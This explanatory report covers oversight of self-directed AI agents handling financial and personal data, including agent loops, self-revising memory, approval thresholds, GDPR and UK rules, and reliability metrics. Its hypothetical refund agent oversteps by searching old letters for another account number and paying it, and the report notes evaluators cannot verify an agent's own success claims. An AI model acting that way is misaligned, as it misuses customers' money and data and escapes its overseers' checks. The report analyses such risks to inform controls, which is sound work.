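# Overseeing self-directed AI agents that handle financial and personal data

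## What self-directed agents are and what oversight means

A self-directed agent is an AI system that receives a goal, chooses the steps to reach it, and carries them out with tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Banks, companies and households have begun to use these agents on sensitive data, meaning financial records and personal data whose misuse or disclosure can harm the people they describe. Much of the agents' appeal is that they can work unattended. People keep this safe through oversight, which means setting limits, approving or refusing particular actions, watching the work, and inspecting and repairing it afterwards.

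### How a language model becomes an agent

A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text. It cannot open an account record or send money by itself. Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, describes what developers add to it: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

The tools are actions that the model can request, such as looking up a customer or sending a message. The model only writes the request. Ordinary software around it, called the harness or scaffold, carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. An overseer can therefore add a rule or a human reviewer to the harness to stop a request before it is carried out. The conversation so far serves as the agent's short-term memory. For long-term memory, Willison suggests giving the agent more tools for saving notes and reading them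 later. The goal determines when the agent should stop.

For example, a hypothetical lender uses a "refund agent" to handle 10,000 refund requests a month. The agent reads account records, makes payments and revises its own instructions each night based on that day's cases.

### One pass of the iteration loop

The iteration loop is the cycle in which an agent plans, acts, checks the result and tries again without a new human instruction. Suppose a customer writes that the lender charged the same late fee twice. The refund agent plans to check the claim against the account history. It acts by requesting that record, which the harness returns. It then checks the record and finds two identical charges. The customer still has no refund, so the agent starts another cycle and tries to send a payment. The payment system rejects it because the account on file has closed. The agent searches the customer's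 old letters, finds a different account number and tries that one.

A programmer would admire that last step in a coding agent, but at a lender it may send the money to a former spouse. The agent runs the same kind of loop in both settings, but it gets poorer feedback at the lender. Zhu and Chen's *Toward Self-Evolving Data Agents for Autonomous Data Analysis* points out that compilers, tests and error messages give a coding agent clear signals, whereas in data analysis the correct answer is often unknown beforehand. Refunds present some of the same difficulty, because an accepted payment shows that money moved but not whether the lender owed it to that person.

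Something must also decide when the loop ends, and two widely used coding tools handle this differently. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the user sets a completion condition with the command /goal. After each turn, a second, smaller model reads the conversation and judges the condition met, not yet met or impossible, according to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*. If the verdict is "not yet met", the agent starts another turn, guided by the evaluator's reason. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* explains that in Codex the working model may itself mark the goal complete, but is instructed to compare the goal with test results, files or other evidence first.

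Claude Code's evaluator judges the work afresh, but it cannot run commands or open files. It sees only what the working agent has put into the conversation. If the lender had built the refund agent this way, the agent could report that a refund was paid correctly, and the evaluator could not check the ledger.

### Three timescales

All the attempts in the late-fee case belong to one task. Retrying of this kind takes minutes or hours, and unless the agent saves something, it leaves the next case untouched. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, distinguish adaptation during a task from adaptation between tasks. For an agent to count as self-evolving, they require a persistent change that grows out of the agent's own experience and aims at better performance in future. In simplified form, their equation for the process is:

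next agent = f(current agent, record of what it did, feedback)

"Agent" here means the whole system: the model, its instructions and memory, its tools and the control flow that connects them. The function f is whatever procedure turns experience into a revision. The equation implies that an agent tested once and then left running keeps changing after the test. A month after the refund agent passed the lender's test, it has been through about thirty nightly revisions, and a revised instruction can alter behaviour well outside the cases that prompted it.

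Those nightly revisions belong to the middle timescale, on which an agent carries lessons from one session to the next. Anthropic offers a very similar process called "dreaming", which its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduces as a research preview. On a schedule, software reviews past sessions and stored memories, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes, and rewrites the memory that later sessions will read. Customers choose whether the new memory takes effect automatically or waits for a person to review it. Anthropic announced the feature on 6 May 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’*, 2026). People also build similar processes themselves. Tunguz, an investor, describes a nightly loop that collects every task his assistant failed.

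On the slowest timescale, an agent changes its own code or model. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates updates to the harness, which includes the agent's prompts, memory, tools and control logic, from updates to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Harness updates are typically faster and easier to reverse, while weight updates consolidate a gain across many tasks. An overseer can read a new instruction or piece of code and delete it, but cannot pick out one bad lesson from the weights of a retrained model. In 2025, Gao and colleagues still described self-evolution without any human intervention as an aspiration rather than the norm.

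Self-change is any lasting change an agent makes to what governs its later behaviour, whether memory, instructions, tools, workflow or weights. Retrying alone does not count. But the two can overlap, because an agent retrying a task can save notes that remain after the task ends, and the technique that made loops popular among programmers encouraged this.

### From the Ralph loop to personal agents

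The developer Geoffrey Huntley published a method named after Ralph Wiggum, a character in *The Simpsons*. HumanLayer's *A Brief History of Ralph* dates its publication to July 2025. Huntley's *Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* describes one line of script that repeatedly feeds the same prompt to a coding agent. Each pass starts with an empty conversation and takes on one item of work. Files carry information between passes, including a plan and an instruction file that the agent is allowed to update when it learns something about running the project. Lessons recorded in one pass therefore guide later ones, including those in a session the following week.

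Huntley acknowledged that some mornings he woke to code that did not compile, and had to choose between resetting the project to an earlier version and writing new prompts to fix it. HumanLayer adds that loops left running too long produced odd features, such as support for post-quantum cryptography.

The makers of coding tools soon adopted the idea. Anthropic released an official Ralph plugin in December 2025, according to DreamHost's *The Ralph Wiggum Loop, From First Principles*. OpenAI added /goal to Codex at the end of April 2026. In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Willison (2026) called it OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop, which stops when Codex judges the goal complete or has used a set number of tokens, the units of text that models process. Claude Code added its command in May, according to PHP Architect's *Introduction to Loop Engineering* (2026). On 21 May OpenAI made its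 goal mode generally available and promised that Codex would keep working "even across hours or days" (quoted in gihyo.jp, 2026). PHP Architect warns that an agent running for hours accumulates stale context and slowly drifts from its goal.

Self-directed agents were also spreading beyond programming. OpenAI announced in *Codex for (almost) everything* (2026) that Codex could operate a user's computer, remember preferences and take on repeatable work. The company said more than 3 million developers used Codex each week, but that figure does not show how many let it run unattended.

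By autumn 2026, consumer agents included Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots and Gemini Spark. Adevărul's *Agenții de inteligență artificială nu mai așteaptă instrucțiuni* relays an account of them by Ethan Mollick, who teaches at the Wharton School. He traces their design to an earlier product, OpenClaw. The agent gets access to the user's computer and accounts, including email and financial documents, and can act on what it finds while the user is doing something else. One of Mollick's agents found a mistake in a letter to his local authority and prepared the correction. Muse found that a flight voucher was about to expire and, when he asked, contacted the airline to extend it. These are one enthusiast's anecdotes, and Mollick himself does not know how well such agents will cope with long, monotonous work, such as refund requests.

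### How widely financial firms use them

The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance surveyed an industry sample of 203 fintechs and 149 traditional financial institutions for *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Of these respondents, 52% said they were actively adopting agentic AI, with 29% running pilots and 23% at the more mature stages that the Centre calls "scaling" or "transforming". Adoption was higher among fintechs (57%) than among traditional institutions (45%).

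Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026) describes the firms in the 52% as "experimenting" with agentic AI, which fits the pilots better than "active adoption" does. According to Fintech News Switzerland, the fieldwork ran from October 2025 to January 2026, so the answers predate the goal commands and may understate present use. The figure also covers agentic AI in general, so it does not show how many agents make payments or rewrite their own instructions. The respondents did share the worries that such agents raise. Among industry firms, 74% named data privacy and protection as one of the main risks of AI, and 55% named the loss of human oversight.

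### Why sensitive data raises the stakes

Huntley could reset a broken project to yesterday's version and lose only a night's work. Emailing a customer's bank statement to the wrong address cannot be undone. The sender can apologise and ask the recipient to delete it, but the recipient has already read it. Payments fall between these two cases, because a lender can ask the receiving bank to return the money but may recover nothing if the account is already empty.

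Memory is another, less obvious way for an agent to disclose personal data. A lesson drawn from one customer's case can contain that customer's details, which the agent may then reveal to someone else. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that traces each memory to the agent and session it came from, and ways to restore an earlier version or redact the history. These functions can correct what is stored, but they don't affect messages the agent has already sent.

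The people at risk are often not the agent's users. The refund agent's user is the lender, but the customers, who never chose it, bear the consequences of a leaked record or a wrongly refused refund. In a household, someone who connects an agent to an inbox consents only for themselves, but the inbox also holds messages from relatives, colleagues and doctors who did not consent. None of these people can watch the agent, stop it or hold the software responsible. Willison objects to treating agents as replacement staff because accountability remains with humans.

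### Approval before, supervision during, review after

Human approval means that a person must agree before an action takes effect. Claude Code's manual mode, for example, requires approval for any tool call that the user's settings do not already allow. Approval is the only form of human oversight that can prevent the first harmful payment as well as later ones. It works only if the approver understands the request, and only for actions that someone thought to list as needing approval. If payments need approval but reading records does not, the refund agent can open thousands of files without approval.

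Approving everything the refund agent does would also take 500 hours a month, at three minutes a request. The lender would probably use an escalation trigger instead, which is a stated condition, such as an amount above which the agent must hand the case to a person. The Financial Stability Board, an international standard-setter, proposes approval above payment thresholds in draft guidance that Reuters (2026) reported. Many small wrong payments would still go through below the threshold. People can also give up approval almost without noticing. In Claude Code, auto mode removes the question before each tool call and /goal removes the pause after each turn, so a user who switches on both for convenience has an agent that runs unattended.

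Supervision means that someone watches the agent at work and can pause or stop it. This can end a run of bad payments early, but it cannot prevent the first one. Supervision also depends on what the person can see. Claude Code's status view helps a user judge progress by showing the goal, the time elapsed, the number of turns, the tokens spent and the evaluator's latest reason. To find out which records the agent opened, the user would have to read the transcript. In a non-interactive run with default settings, nothing appears on screen until the end. Speed makes supervision harder still. Reuters reported the Board's warning that agents could stray from a firm's intentions without staff being aware or able to intervene quickly.

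Review takes place after the agent has acted, and it relies on logs, samples of finished cases and customers' complaints. It comes too late to prevent the harm it finds, but it can stop the same harm from recurring and show whom the lender must compensate. It can also reveal patterns that no single case shows, such as a tendency to refuse customers who write in poor English. Review works less well when there are many cases to check. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance observes that in software engineering, the quantity and speed of AI-generated code are making manual review increasingly ineffective. Firms can add an automated reviewer, a second AI model or classifier that judges the agent's proposed or completed actions, to cover more cases than people could. Someone at the firm is still accountable for errors that neither the agent nor the automated reviewer catches.

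For an agent that changes itself, what people approve matters as much as when they approve it. A clerk who reads the refund agent's proposed new instructions each morning, before they take effect, has a say in every payment that follows that day, whereas approving a single refund affects only that refund. The reading might take ten minutes, although an instruction that looks harmless can still lead to bad results across several hundred cases.

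## Deciding which tasks may be left to an agent

Before a lender deploys a refund agent, someone has to decide how much the agent may do on its own for each task. It may complete some tasks alone and only propose others for a person to decide, and there are a few it should not handle. These decisions should be made for each task because the same software can be harmless when it drafts a letter and dangerous when it labels a customer a fraudster. The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, tells organisations in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) to set the degree of autonomy separately for each use of personal data, and to justify and document the decision with evidence.

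### Four grading factors

A task's grade depends on its effect on the customer, the value at risk, how easily someone can undo it, and how uncertain the agent's judgement is. A bad result on any one of these is reason enough to involve a human. Averaging them would be a mistake, because a fraud marker costs the lender nothing to apply, and that would partly hide the harm to the customer.

A decision's effect on a person depends on their circumstances as well as the sum. Most customers would find a refused €40 refund annoying, but someone with €10 left until payday may be unable to pay a bill.

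The value at risk is the total amount the agent could mishandle before anyone notices. Suppose 8,000 of the month's 10,000 requests end in a small refund averaging €30, and the agent pays 2% of these wrongly. The lender loses 160 × €30, or €4,800. A clerk checking all 8,000 at three minutes each would need 400 hours, costing €8,000 at €20 an hour, so the lender might reasonably let the agent pay. But the 2% is based on past cases, and one bad nightly revision could push the rate far higher. A daily ceiling on total payments would limit the resulting loss, whereas a limit on each payment would still allow any number of small wrong ones.

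Reversibility depends on whether the lender can restore the earlier position and whether it would find out that it needed to. The AEPD lists payments, sent messages and permanent deletion of data as examples of irreversible actions.

Uncertainty grows with the length of the task. The AEPD describes an agent that writes a poor database query, receives incomplete data, treats it as complete and then carries out the wrong tasks. Even an agent with a 98% chance of getting each step right would complete a ten-step case correctly only about 82% of the time (0.98 to the power of 10), assuming the errors are independent.

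### Five acts of the refund agent

The table applies the four factors to five acts. The grades are judgements, and a lender with different customers might reach others.

| Act | Effect on the customer | Value at risk | Can the lender undo it? | Uncertainty | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a record | Slight, if the record belongs to the case | Low | No, but a log shows the access | Low | Alone, for the open case only |
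| Drafting a reply | None until someone sends it | None | Yes | Moderate | Alone; sending is a separate act |
| Paying a small refund | Usually welcome | Small each time, large in total | Only if the recipient returns the money | Low for a plain duplicate charge | Alone within limits, otherwise propose |
| Refusing a refund | From trivial to serious | Low for the lender | Yes, if the customer complains | Often high | Propose |
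| Marking a customer as a suspected fraudster | Severe | High for the customer | Only partly | High | Not touch |

Even a harmless act such as reading needs limits. The AEPD gives the example of an organisation that wants to know whether one employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list or just ask the organiser about that employee. Similarly, the refund agent can query the ledger to check whether a fee appears twice without retrieving a year of transactions.

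Paying small refunds is the hardest task to decide on. The AEPD describes a scale that runs from autonomous execution of low-risk work to mandatory human intervention where the risk is high. Its list of acts that may need human approval includes payments, which could be read literally as covering every payment, but the list is a set of suggestions. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) gives a more permissive example in *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report on agentic AI, in which a person lets an agent make purchases up to a set amount and requires it to ask above that. The refund agent also needs a limit on where it can send money. If it may pay only into the account that the fee came from, it cannot send a refund to an old account number it has found in a letter.

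A clerk should decide whether to refuse a loan, with the agent's reasons and the relevant records at hand, because lenders are tempted to automate refusals. They lose nothing when a refusal is wrong, and they hear only from the customers who complain.

When fraud is suspected, the agent may collect the transactions that look suspicious and send them to an investigator. It should not be able to apply a fraud marker itself, because other systems may act on the marker before anyone has reviewed the transactions.

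### When EU law requires a person

The law also limits which decisions the lender may leave to an agent. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has such an effect. The Court treats Article 22 as prohibiting these decisions in principle, so a lender can break the law even if no customer objects.

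The lender may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the customer explicitly consents. Where the lender relies on the contract or on consent, the customer has the right to obtain human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome. The lender must also disclose that it automates such decisions and provide meaningful information about the logic involved. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses special categories of data, such as health records.

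Most small refunds fall well below the Article 22 threshold. The AEPD looks for a decision that could significantly affect a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, have a prolonged or permanent impact, or in extreme cases exclude people or discriminate against them. The GDPR's example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Refusing a €30 refund is rarely comparable, but refusing a €900 refund to someone behind on rent might be. Acts outside Article 22 can still do harm, and the AEPD gives the example of an agent that sends personal data by email.

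The scope of the contract exception depends on how "necessary" is interpreted, since a clerk could nearly always make the decision instead. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to apply the exception even when a person could have made the decision. Lenders could then automate refusals more easily, although customers could still ask for a person to intervene. The existing text applies unless EU lawmakers adopt the change.

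### When a score is already a decision

The CJEU's SCHUFA judgment is named after the German credit agency it concerned. A lender refused the claimant, OQ, a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weighting secret. It maintained that its clients made the actual decisions.

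If SCHUFA was right that it had decided nothing, it owed OQ no explanation, and the lender could not give her a proper one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The Court closed this gap by holding that a score is itself a decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases.

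A human signature at the end of the process may therefore not be enough. Suppose the lender ignores its own grading and lets the refund agent apply fraud markers, and an investigator then freezes nearly every marked account without looking further. The marker plays the determining role, so there is a good argument that the lender made an automated decision when the agent applied it. The argument is not certain to succeed, because the Court was dealing with an agency, a bank and a customer, and worried that splitting the process between the agency and the bank would leave a gap in the customer's legal protection. Here, the lender holds all the information and cannot shift responsibility to another organisation. It would still have to show that the investigator exercised some judgement, which is hard if the investigator almost never disagrees with the agent.

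### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The UK has moved away from a general prohibition on automating significant decisions. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and rely more on safeguards. A lender may now automate significant decisions if it tells customers, lets them contest the result and provides human intervention on request. Tighter restrictions remain for special category data, and the lender cannot use "recognised legitimate interest", a list of pre-approved public-interest purposes, as its legal basis.

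Whether a decision counts as automated still determines which duties apply. In its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO says that if a person sets a simple rule and software merely applies it, the person has made the decision. Its example is a business that chooses in advance which payment cards to accept. A lender could argue the same about a rule that refunds any fee charged twice on one day. But the refund agent revises its instructions every night, and after a few weeks it may be applying rules that no person chose. The argument then fails unless someone has approved the revisions.

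The ICO expects the person involved to consider the relevant data, understand the system and have authority to change the outcome before it takes effect. This must happen for every decision. Spot checks do not suffice, because a clerk who samples 5% of refusals leaves the other 95% without human involvement. Designing the system does not count as human involvement, nor does a review that takes place only if the customer complains.

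The ICO says that freezing someone's bank account over possible fraud can be a significant decision. Whether a smaller decision is significant may depend on the customer. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they can confidently identify the people a decision would seriously affect. UK law would therefore let the lender automate refusals if it offered all customers a proper way to challenge them. Having a clerk decide each refusal is stricter than the law requires, and protects customers who would never appeal.

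These details could change. The ICO, which became the Information Commission on 30 September 2026, still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the statutory code will start in 2027 at the earliest.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

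Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, to a degree that matches each system's risk, autonomy and context. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system. They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

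In private finance, the high-risk uses are evaluating people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, and assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance. EU lawmakers have postponed the duties for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Refunding fees is not on the list, so Article 14 would probably not cover the refund agent, but it would if the lender began using refund requests to reassess customers' credit. The creditworthiness category also explicitly excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so the most serious of the five acts may fall outside Article 14. A customer whom the agent wrongly suspects would then have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR for protection.

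### Who remains responsible

Neither the Spanish nor the UK authority accepts the agent's autonomy as a defence. Under the GDPR, responsibility rests with the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. The AEPD treats an agent as one of the means a controller chooses. If the lender buys the agent as a service, the supplier will usually be a processor, which handles data on the lender's behalf. The lender must still check the supplier's terms, trace where the data goes and document each company's role. The AEPD also warns organisations against shifting all responsibility onto the user or the human supervisor, a warning that would cover a clerk who has three minutes per case.

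The ICO also concludes that agents are not legal entities and that organisations remain responsible for errors, even if they would like to blame the software. It concedes that developers and deployers cannot fully control an agent's behaviour, but they do decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to accept. It places some of the responsibility on suppliers, since the public is unlikely to have the skills to govern an agent.

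These documents differ in standing. The AEPD's is guidance for organisations and does not cover household use. The law firm Freshfields, in *Autonomous AI Agents and the GDPR* (2026), called it the most detailed from any European authority so far. The ICO says its report is not formal guidance, as Inside Privacy notes in *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*. The ICO became more specific on 8 October 2026, when it asked organisations for evidence on how they manage agents. According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), it suggested registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and set permissions. An official added that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance".

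The controller may also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to people and the measures that would reduce them. The GDPR requires one before any processing that is likely to create a high risk. The AEPD thinks that whether using an agent triggers this duty depends on the task. Drafting replies might not require an assessment, but one is mandatory when an organisation evaluates people systematically and extensively by automated means and bases significant decisions on the result. Fraud marking fits this description well. If the lender already has an assessment for its refund process, the AEPD advises reviewing it once an agent takes over. As a minimum security check, the AEPD recommends a "Rule of 2", under which an agent should not combine all three of untrusted input, sensitive data and unsupervised action.

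### Can the purpose stay fixed when the steps do not?

Under the GDPR, organisations must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in ways incompatible with those purposes. They may process only the data that those purposes require. Critics can fairly object that these principles suit software whose designers wrote down every step, whereas nobody can list beforehand which data a self-directed agent will use. When the refund agent searched a customer's old letters for another account number, it may have opened one in which she asked for more time to pay during an illness, although nobody at the lender had decided to use that letter for refunds.

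The regulators concede much of this. The ICO expects that future agents may repurpose information or seek out new personal data without the person's knowledge. Some people it consulted argued that restricting access to data and tools would significantly limit what agents can do. The AEPD observes that a small variation, such as a delayed response from another system, can cause an agent to take different steps each time. This makes checks before deployment less reliable.

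Data protection regulators hold that the organisation sets the purpose for using data, whatever steps the agent takes. The AEPD says that using an agent is never a purpose in itself, and that organisations must ensure every subtask is necessary for the purpose they have set. Keeping a past customer's case in memory to improve later answers needs its own justification. The ICO warns against defining a purpose so broadly that it covers anything an agent might do. It also tells organisations not to give agents access to information just because it might be useful later.

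To put this into practice, the AEPD suggests that people fix the main steps and let the agent work out the detail within each. The lender could require the agent to check the fee, check the account on file, and then either pay or escalate. The agent would have no step for searching old letters, and if the account were closed, it would send the case to a clerk.

This works well for refunds, where people can divide the work in advance, but less well for an instruction such as "sort out my finances", where the user wants the agent to find steps that nobody thought of. The ICO says it is unclear which technical measures could let agents achieve such goals while using data appropriately. In October it also questioned whether a general explanation before the work begins is transparent enough, and suggested notifications and approval steps along the way, even if they add some friction. Until better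 controls exist, a company that cannot keep an agent's use of data within a stated purpose should not give it the task.

### What bank supervisors were asking in October 2026

US banks have less written guidance on agents than on their older models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced 2011 guidance on managing the risks of models. The Federal Reserve expects its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The regulators excluded generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving", a passage quoted in American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. Other AI models remain covered, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with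 Risk-Based Approach*. The guidance can therefore cover a bank's conventional credit-scoring model but not the agent that consults it.

The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that, despite the exclusion, banks must still manage agents under the general expectations for risk and governance. It adds that the regulators plan to request information on banks' use of AI, including agents.

Supervisors have been questioning banks directly, according to a Reuters report in the Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The report, dated 13 October, relies on six unnamed people, and the US regulators and the Bank of England declined to comment. European supervisors concentrated on recovery from cyberattacks. The European Central Bank had given lenders until the end of October to produce plans against AI-enabled threats. Supervisors also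 asked euro-zone banks to map where they and their suppliers use AI, and to make sure they could switch systems off and restart them in a controlled way. One source said significant gaps remained at some firms.

The US inquiries focused more on agents, especially those that banks use in cybersecurity. Regulators asked what limits banks place on agents, who monitors and approves their actions, and whether the bank can trace and audit their decisions. They also asked what stops an agent from exceeding its authority, whether people remain involved in key decisions, and how the bank can shut an agent down. They were still gathering information and had not told lenders what to do. A lender that has graded each act in writing can already answer the questions about limits and human involvement, but it needs test results and logs to show that the agent complies.

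## Testing whether an agent is reliable enough

A lender's first figure is likely to be the agent's average success rate, the share of test cases it handled correctly. That figure is suitable when someone checks the agent's work. If a clerk reads every letter the agent drafts and nine in ten are right, the clerk avoids most of the typing and rewrites the tenth. Without the clerk, the tenth letter goes out uncorrected. The average also doesn't show whether the agent would get the same case right again, whether it can tell which cases it is likely to get wrong, or how much damage its mistakes do. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant and still be unacceptable when it works alone.

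### How small error rates add up

A single refund takes a few steps, but an agent that reconciles a month of fees against the ledger might take 50. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it will get all 50 right only 61% of the time (0.99^50), compared with 82% for the ten-step case at 98% a step. To reach 95%, it would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time, a tenth as many errors.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Real agents recover when a tool returns an error message, because they can try again. They are much less likely to recover from a wrong figure that no tool rejects, so the calculation fits unnoticed errors best.

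Repetition has the same effect as length. If runs are independent, an agent that does a task correctly 90% of the time has only a 43% chance of doing it correctly eight times in a row (0.9^8). Researchers call the chance that all k attempts succeed pass^k. They also use pass@k, the chance that at least one succeeds, which is practically 100% for the same agent over eight attempts. A programmer who can test eight versions of a program and keep one that works may care only about pass@k. The lender needs every customer's refund to be right, so a supplier's pass@k figure doesn't show whether the agent is reliable enough.

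An agent's repeated runs on the same task are often not independent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how a GPT-5 agent performed on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, the agent would be expected to succeed eight times in a row on about 0.4% of the tasks, rather than on at least a third of them.

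For the lender, the 43% still holds for eight different requests picked at random, but the pattern of failures affects which customers are harmed and what the lender can do about it. If the agent always fails on joint accounts, the same customers are harmed every month. Running the agent again will not help them, but the lender can find the pattern and send joint accounts to a clerk. If the failures are scattered at random, no such rule will catch them, but running each case twice and comparing the answers would catch many.

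### Consistency, calibration and severity

Consistency is the degree to which an agent gets the same result when it repeats the same task. Rabanser and colleagues run each task several times, work out the success rate p for that task, and score it as:

consistency = (2p − 1)²

Each task gets a score for repeatability, and the agent's overall score is the average across all tasks. A task that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, four successes out of five score 0.36, and three out of five score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the formula ignores whether the answers are right. Two agents with the same 90% average success rate can therefore score differently. An agent that always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth scores 1, while one with a 90% chance on every task scores about 0.64 over many runs.

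The Princeton group also compares the actions an agent takes each time it does a task. Models tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order. The order may not matter to a customer who gets the right refund, but it matters to an auditor and to anyone who has tested one order of events, such as checking the account before paying, and assumes the agent will keep to it.

Calibration is the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success. When a well-calibrated agent reports 80% confidence, it is right in about 80% of those cases. This is useful to an overseer only if the agent's confidence also varies from case to case. The ability to separate likely successes from likely failures is called discrimination. If the refund agent handles 10,000 requests, gets 200 wrong and reports 98% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but the lender can't tell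 which 200 to check. If it instead reports low confidence on 500 cases that include 150 of the errors, clerks can check those 500 in 25 hours, at three minutes each. Only 50 errors then remain in the other 9,500 cases, a rate of about 0.5%.

The Brier score takes both properties into account. It is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Confident mistakes worsen the score most. A wrong answer given with 95% confidence adds 0.90 to the total before averaging, compared with 0.36 for one given with 60% confidence.

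Severity is how much harm a failure does. Rabanser and colleagues give a broken rule a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, for low, medium or high severity, and calculate safety as:

safety = 1 − (chance of a violation × average severity of violations)

An agent that commits minor violations in 4% of cases and one that commits grave violations in 1% both score 0.99 on this formula. A lender should not treat them as equals, and needs to see the frequency and severity of violations separately. The Princeton group similarly keeps safety out of its overall reliability score, because good behaviour in 99 cases can hide a catastrophe in the hundredth. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the severity of agents' failures as heavy-tailed, meaning most do little harm and a few are catastrophic. A short trial can easily miss the expensive cases and show an average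 loss of only a few euros.

### What a clean trial proves

Suppose the refund agent passes all 300 test cases. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and a higher failure rate would make that chance smaller. The lender can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. That could still mean up to 100 failures in a month of 10,000 requests.

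Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: after n clean cases, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

| Clean cases | Upper limit on failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures a month still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 26 | 11% | About 1,100 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

One failure in the 300 tests raises the limit to about 1.6%, or 160 failures a month. The test in the last row would need as many requests as the lender receives in three months, so testing alone cannot show that an agent almost never makes a certain mistake. If a mistake is serious enough to require that assurance, the lender needs software that makes it impossible.

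The table also assumes that the cases are a random sample of the requests the agent will face. Testing it on 300 simple duplicate charges shows very little about how it handles closed accounts. Running 60 cases five times each doesn't count as 300 cases either, because an agent that can handle a case once will often handle it again. The scoring must also be accurate. If the scorer misses one error in three, some of the runs marked clean contain errors.

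### What time horizons measure

METR's time horizons are the best-known figures for how much work an agent can do alone. METR gives models more than a hundred software tasks, runs each task six times, and records how long human experts need for the same tasks. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance. Readers often mistake these horizons for the time an agent can safely run unattended.

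In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (the length of task it can complete half the time) at 16 hours or more. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), citing Ethan Mollick, gives its 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes, while the writer Ramez Naam gives 4 hours. On either figure, the tasks the model can handle are at least three-quarters shorter at 80% reliability than at 50%. The drop was steeper for Claude Opus 4.5, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

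A lender would want 99% or better, and METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, and very short ones, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. As a rough extrapolation, a curve of the type METR uses, plotted against the logarithm of task length and passing through 50% at 16 hours and 80% at 3 hours 6 minutes, reaches 99% at about four minutes and 99.9% at about 16 seconds. These figures come from the part of the curve with the least data behind it, and they concern software tasks, so they don't predict how reliably an agent would handle refunds. But they show how a model that can sometimes do two days' work might still get one in a hundred three-minute jobs wrong.

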